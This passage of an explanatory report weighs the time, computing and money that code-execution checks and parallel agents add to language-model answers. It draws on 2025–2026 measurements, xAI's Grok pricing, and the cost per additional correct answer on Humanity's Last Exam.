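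That comparison is hard to automate. The study also tested a monitor that withheld an answer if it contained a number that appeared in none of the tool outputs. With GPT-4o-mini, only 24 percent of the answers it blocked were wrong, compared with about 56 percent of all answers, so blocking answers at random would have worked better. The rule treated list numbers and parts of dates as invented results. It would also block an answer containing a correct total that the model had added up itself, unless that total appeared in a tool output.

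Some systems, such as Grok's multi-agent mode, do not show the user a complete log. In that case, the user can ask for the program and the data and run the check independently. If the program uses no random numbers or changing data, its output should match the reported output. A match does not prove that the model ran the program, but the user's own result does not depend on whether it did.

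## What a code check costs in time and computing

Running a short program takes a fraction of a second. The language model accounts for most of the time and computing in a code check, because it has to write the program, read the output and decide what to do next. Running agents in parallel multiplies the computing but increases the waiting time by a smaller factor.

### Waiting time and computing

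Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A code check adds output tokens for the program and the reasoning around it, and input tokens for the result. The model produces output tokens one at a time, so they add waiting time as well as computing.

Running the code mainly adds waiting time. It uses an ordinary processor, which is cheap compared with the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the model. Large test suites and programs that try millions of cases are exceptions.

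Each new attempt after a failure adds time and computing, and both can grow faster than the number of attempts because the model processes the whole conversation again each round. If the conversation starts at 4,000 tokens and every round adds 1,000, the model reads 85,000 tokens over ten rounds, about 21 times as many as in one round. Caching the earlier text reduces this repeated processing but does not eliminate it.

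Running agents in parallel mainly adds computing rather than waiting time. Four agents that each work for five minutes do 20 minutes of work, but the user waits only about five minutes, plus the time it takes to compare the answers. The wait becomes longer and less predictable if the system needs every agent to finish. If each agent independently has a 10 percent chance of taking more than ten minutes, the chance that at least one does is 34 percent with four agents (1 − 0.9⁴) and 81 percent with 16.

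### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The sandbox itself is fast. *EffGen* (2026), which describes a framework for agents built on small models, reports a median of 28 milliseconds to start an isolated interpreter and run a trivial Python program.

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models the known terms of a long logical formula and 32 rows of data, and asked for the next term. Each answer takes more calculation as the number of known terms grows. Running the code took less than a second, so most of the wait came from the model's own work. The largest increase in token use with code was about 35 percent, in models with 4 billion parameters. Models with 30 billion parameters often used fewer tokens with code, probably because a short program replaced a long written calculation.

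Koplow and colleagues also tested whether further attempts help. With 127 known terms, the larger reasoning model often needed only one run, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and revising. In another test, they turned off code execution after a successful step and let the models revise their next answer up to three times. Accuracy never rose above 0.4 percent, so the extra rounds used tokens without a useful gain.

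Writing, running and repairing code takes much longer than running it once. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) reports average Python tool times ranging from 5.5 seconds for GPT-4o to 52.9 seconds for DeepSeek-R1. It attributes the difference mainly to how much debugging the models did.

In *AgentCgroup* (2026), model reasoning took less than half the time two coding agents spent on software tasks (40 to 45 percent). Tool execution took 13 to 24 percent, and starting up the agent and its environment took 31 to 48 percent. Excluding start-up, tools took between 0 and 86 percent of the remaining time, depending on the task.

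*TraceLab* (2026) timed 253,391 tool calls by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The most common tool runs commands, and the commands themselves took 33.8 of the 97.8 hours between request and result. Across all tools, the typical delay outside execution was 0.13 seconds, but in the slowest 1 percent of calls it was 10 seconds or more. The researchers suspect that these calls were waiting for a person or an automatic system to approve the command.

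*Prefix Executability* (2026) measured the cost of adding a step that checks an agent's plan and revises it if necessary. The check used further model requests rather than a program. The table compares this method with ReAct, a standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, on airline and retail tasks.

| Model | Extra tokens | Extra time in model requests |
|---|---|---|
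| GPT-5.4 | 14% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 20% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 7% | 8% |

Tokens and time did not rise together, so a token count alone is a poor guide to how long a user will wait.

A check takes far less time and computing when someone has written the program in advance. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a fixed program that inspects a coding agent's workspace to catch invalid tool calls before they run. The program took a median of 1.5 milliseconds and used no tokens. Language models doing the same job took 14.5 to 17.7 seconds, about 10,000 times as long, and used between 1,900 and 19,200 tokens per action. A fixed program works for recurring questions, such as whether a file exists, but a new word problem needs a new program.

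Energy measurements are scarcer. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that energy per token on reasoning tasks differed by less than 1 percent between a model's thinking modes, so the total depended on how many tokens it produced. Components other than the GPUs used 41 to 45 percent of the system's energy, which studies that measure only GPUs leave out. The GPUs also sat idle while tools ran, which raises an agent's energy use per token. None of these findings measures how much energy a code check uses. A November review, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), describes the energy use of AI agents as "largely unexplored" and calls for measuring tool execution separately.

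### What developers pay now

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI, charges developers for both tokens and tool calls. According to SpaceXSI's *Pricing*, last updated in October 2026, Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached ones and $6 per million output tokens. Hidden reasoning counts toward the bill. Code execution costs $5 per 1,000 calls, or half a cent each, which is also the price of about 830 output tokens.

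The table estimates the cost of one short check. The token counts are assumptions.

| Part of the check | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the program, with reasoning | 1,000 output tokens | 0.60 cents |
| Running it | 1 call | 0.50 cents |
| Rereading the conversation | 4,000 cached tokens | 0.20 cents |
| Reading the program's output | 100 input tokens | 0.02 cents |

The total is about 1.3 cents per answer, or $13 for 1,000 answers. If the model needs three attempts, the cost is at least 4 cents. Customers can pay twice the token price for priority processing, which shortens the wait for the model but doesn't make a long program run faster.

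The multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 costs $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, the same as the single-agent version. The multi-agent version costs more per question because xAI bills the tokens and tool calls of every agent, including those whose work the user doesn't see. If each agent produces 20,000 output tokens and runs code twice, one agent costs 6 cents before input tokens, four cost 24 cents and 16 cost 96 cents. xAI warns in its guide that the larger setup is also slower.

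Grok 4.7 has the same token prices as Grok 4.6, but SpaceXAI, as the company then called itself, said the new model works longer on difficult tasks. Working longer usually uses more tokens, so the same task may cost more.

### The price and speed of Grok 4 Heavy

At launch, xAI charged $300 a month or $3,000 a year for SuperGrok Heavy, the plan that included Grok 4 Heavy. SuperGrok, which included only the standard Grok 4, cost $30 a month or $300 a year. Developers could buy Grok 4 for $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, but they could not buy Heavy this way, so it never had a public price per answer.

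The company has since changed its subscription plans. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (October 2026) lists paid plans at $8, $30, $100 and $200 a month and does not mention Heavy. Existing SuperGrok subscribers can keep their plan and price.

xAI's launch post pictures Heavy with three agents, each with about 10 minutes left, and the label "Thought for 10 minutes." The standard Grok 4 takes one minute on the word puzzle in the same post. Both times are illustrations, not averages. During the launch video, Heavy took about four and a half minutes to estimate each baseball team's odds of winning the World Series, according to Metacast's transcript, *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025).

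Epoch AI called Heavy's response times "unpredictably long." Its two mathematicians found that even the standard Grok 4 took longer to respond than other leading models.

In the Metacast transcript, Musk says that Heavy uses "roughly" an order of magnitude, or about ten times, more test-time compute than Grok 4. Test-time compute is the computing a system uses to answer a question. Musk was estimating in passing, and xAI has not published a measurement. His figure is easy to confuse with the tenfold increase in computing used to train Grok 4, which the company announced at the launch.

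Three agents that each did the work of one Grok 4 would use three times the computing, plus whatever the comparison required. If the picture is accurate, a tenfold increase would mean that each agent also worked longer, or that comparing the answers took a lot of computing. A Heavy subscription also cost ten times as much, but this doesn't confirm Musk's figure, because the plan included early access to new features and dedicated support.

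### The cost of an additional correct answer

With tools, Grok 4 scored 38.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and Heavy scored 44.4 percent. If one Grok 4 run with tools costs 1 unit and a Heavy run costs 10, the average cost of a correct answer is

1 / 0.386 ≈ 2.6 runs for Grok 4, and 10 / 0.444 ≈ 22.5 runs for Heavy.

The average for Heavy includes all the questions that Grok 4 could have answered at a tenth of the cost. To decide whether Heavy is worth using, one needs the cost of each correct answer it adds:

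(10 − 1) / (0.444 − 0.386) = 9 / 0.058 ≈ 155 runs.

On the full exam of 2,500 questions, Heavy uses the equivalent of 22,500 extra runs to gain 145 correct answers.

This calculation assumes that Musk's estimate is exact and that cost rises in proportion to computing. If Heavy used only three times the computing, the result would be 2/0.058, or about 34 runs. The 5.8-point gain is also uncertain. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95 percent range of about 3.1 to 8.5 points, which puts the result at roughly 105 to 290 runs. The real range is probably narrower, because both systems answered the same questions.

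Subscribers paid an extra $270 a month. Someone who asked 100 questions a month as hard as those on the exam could expect about six more correct answers, at about $47 each. With 1,000 questions a month, if the plan allowed that many, each additional correct answer would cost less than $5. Each one costs more on easier questions, because Grok 4 is nearly always right on those already.

Both systems had Python and web search, so the tenfold increase comes from the extra agents and the work of combining their answers. It includes any programs those agents ran, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from running them, so none of these figures measures a code check alone.

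Tools raised Grok 4's exam score by 13.2 points. Each additional correct answer therefore cost at most 1/0.132, or about 7.6, runs of Grok 4 with tools, even if runs without tools are counted as free. On Musk's estimate, the extra agents cost at least 20 times as much per additional answer as the tools did. This comparison somewhat favors the tools, because they were added first and only the harder questions were left for the agents. The figure for the tools also combines Python and search.

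Code alone can be even cheaper when a question requires a long calculation. In Koplow and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol found the next term in 1 of 100 problems with 255 known terms. With a code tool, it found 44 of 50, counting four server failures as wrong answers. If the tool raised the cost of a run by 35 percent, the largest increase in tokens among the small models, each additional correct answer would cost 0.35/0.87, or about 0.4, of a run without the tool. The researchers designed these problems to be too hard for a model working without code, and the programs calculated the answers instead of checking them, so most questions would yield far fewer additional correct answers for the same added cost.

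### When a selective check saves most of the cost

Given only 15 known terms, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten problems without code, so a code tool could not have improved its score. Checking every answer wastes time and computing when most are already right or when a program could not catch the errors.

The simplest rule is to check only calculations. xAI recommends code for exact numbers and for calculations with several steps that depend on one another. This rule still catches nearly every error that a program could catch, because a program without outside sources could not settle most of the claims it skips. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers contain a calculation. At 1.3 cents per check, checking only those costs about $4 instead of $13.

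Even among calculations, code checks help some kinds more than others. In the GPT-4 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, they helped far more in number theory than in geometry. If a check took the same time and computing in both subjects, an additional correct answer took 14 times as much of each in geometry as in number theory.

Checking only when confidence is low can save as much, but it depends on how well confidence predicts accuracy. Grok 4's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was so far from its accuracy that it would be a poor basis for deciding what to check. A model can also be confident and wrong every time it answers a question, and this method would never check those answers.

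A model's internal activity may predict whether it needs a tool better than the confidence it states. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to make this prediction. In a test of a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,250 tasks, using the probe gave 88.5 percent accuracy with an average of 0.58 tool calls per task. At similar numbers of calls, this was more accurate than asking the model whether it needed a tool. A stricter setting reduced calls further but lowered accuracy.

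Such probes still miss many steps that need a tool. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tested one on 1,993 steps of agents' work, and it was right 75.3 percent of the time. It identified 760 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool (74 percent) and raised a false alarm on 225 of the others. An agent that followed it would use a tool on 49 percent of steps. This is worthwhile if a missed check does little harm, but not if a single wrong figure could ruin a contract.

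Training can also make a model more selective about using tools. *SMART* (2025) reports up to 50 percent fewer unnecessary tool calls than when the original model was given tools without this training. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compared two ways of training a small model to use a search tool. On questions that the original model had answered correctly at least once in five attempts without searching, the selective version searched 49.6 percent of the time and got 79.5 percent right. The other version searched 85.2 percent of the time and got 68.3 percent right. Because the two versions were trained differently, the extra searches may not have caused the additional errors. The result still shows that fewer tool calls need not mean lower accuracy, at least for search.

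When a model runs code, it also has to decide how much to trust the result. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) accepted a program's output only if the model's confidence in the program it had written passed a threshold. Accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the model accepted every output, and when it was so high that the model ignored the tool. A well-chosen threshold removed redundant tool calls and kept the necessary ones.

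The same approach could reduce the computing that parallel agents use. A system could try each question with one agent and call on the others only when the first answer looks doubtful. If the single agent is right 95 percent of the time and a perfect signal identifies its mistakes, only 5 percent of questions go to a system that uses ten times as much computing. The average is then 1.5 runs per question instead of 10.

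On Humanity's Last Exam, this would save much less. Grok 4 with tools got 61.4 percent of the questions wrong, so even with a perfect signal, most questions would go to Heavy. That would add 6.14 runs per question, and each additional correct answer would take up to 106 runs instead of 155.
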